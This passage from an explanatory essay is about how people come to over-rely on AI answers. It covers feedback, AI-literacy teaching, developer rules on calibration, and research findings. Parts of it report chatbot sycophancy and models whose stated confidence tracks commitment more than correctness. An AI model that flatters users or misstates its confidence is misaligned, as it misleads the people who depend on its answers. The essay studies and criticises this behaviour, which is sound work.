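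This advantage shrinks as AI systems improve. If an AI with uninformative confidence is right 95% of the time, Hana does better with a less accurate AI whose confidence is perfectly informative only if that AI is right at least 89% of the time. The advantage also depends on Hana knowing something about the question or being able to look things up. Otherwise, the more accurate AI would always be the better choice.

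### Finding out who was right

People who learn how their decisions turned out can correct their opinions of themselves and the AI. In the income experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, feedback seemed to keep people's confidence from drifting towards the AI's. Feedback may also have been necessary for some of the results above. Li and Steyvers, for example, showed people the right answer after each of 100 trials, which gave them many chances to learn what the AI's confidence meant. The payments for accuracy in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues gave people no such feedback.

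But feedback is rare in ordinary work, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge. The water planner may not find out for years whether her estimate was right, and by then the town may have changed. Other people get feedback on only some of their decisions, which can mislead them.

Suppose Dina's employer uses an AI to screen 1,000 insurance claims, 100 of them fraudulent. The AI flags 80 claims, and 60 of those are fraudulent. The employer investigates only flagged claims, so Dina learns that three quarters of the flags are correct but never hears about the 40 fraudulent claims the AI missed. She could easily believe that it catches nearly all the fraud, when it catches 60%.

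To find out, the employer would have to investigate some of the 920 claims that the AI didn't flag. A random sample of 100 would turn up about four frauds. That is a lot of work for a rough estimate, since finding four would be consistent with anywhere from about 10 to 90 frauds among the 920. Old cases with known outcomes take less work to use, but they help only if somebody investigated them thoroughly at the time.

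### Teaching people about AI

Teaching people how AI works and fails is easier than giving them feedback on every decision. But people who know that chatbots make mistakes don't necessarily know which answers are wrong.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned students in their last years of high school to a control group or a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. The text didn't significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the right recommendations. It seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without helping them recognise its mistakes.

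More practical teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these left out important information.

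| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop were also better at judging which of the chatbot's answers were right, and got slightly higher scores. These results are encouraging, but the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomly assigning individual pupils. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. With only 116 pupils in the analysis, differences between classes could have affected the results considerably.

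Tests of what people know about AI are a weak substitute for tests of their judgement. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had role-played the training of a language model scored higher on an AI-literacy scale than a control group (55.2 compared with 51.4), but not clearly higher on the scale's questions about recognising AI persuasion and its influence. In the LSAT studies, people with higher self-rated technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

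None of these results shows whether teaching brings people's confidence closer to their success rate. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign pupils to a workshop like the French one, ask for a probability with every answer, and use a chatbot that is right about as often as the ones pupils normally use. If the workshop lowered confidence equally in right and wrong answers, it would improve calibration only for pupils who were already overconfident, and it would not improve any pupil's sensitivity.

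### Changing the model

Users wouldn't have to protect themselves as much if chatbots expressed doubt where it was justified and disagreed with people who were wrong. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated about its confidence, to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, and to avoid flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also has a rule against sycophancy.

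The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, ranked possible replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but a model has to choose a reply without certainty that its answer is right, so it also matters how much better each outcome is than the next. If the five outcomes were worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, hedging would never be the best choice. With a probability p of being right, a confident answer would earn 4p − 2 points on average and a hedged one 2p − 1, so the model should answer confidently when p is above 50% and otherwise not answer. If a confident wrong answer were worth −6 points instead, hedging would be best when p is between 50% and about 83%.

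A rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had language models answer questions, state their confidence, and then decide whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether they were right. Such confidence would be much less useful to Hana than that of the best simulated AIs.

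The evidence that such rules make users more realistic is indirect. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that a chatbot's sycophancy can affect people's decisions, but it tested instructions for a short conversation, not a developer's written rules.

Developers also have a commercial reason to hold back, because people tend to prefer models that are agreeable or sound confident. Participants in the puzzle study by Fregosi and colleagues rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, while helpful labels scored only slightly higher than misleading ones (2.21 compared with 2.09). If a company chose between two models by asking users which was more useful, the one that sounded surer would have a large advantage, even if its confidence meant very little.

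Too much hedging is also a problem. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and a standard warning under every answer makes people reject one answer in ten, right or wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, they will reject 5 wrong ones and 95 right ones. People who see the same warning every day will also probably stop reading it.

A specific doubt should do less harm, especially if the user can check it quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The water planner would get little from a note that AI can make mistakes, but she could do more with one saying that the 12 million litres assumes 150 litres per person, because she can compare that assumption with the town's own figure in a minute or two.
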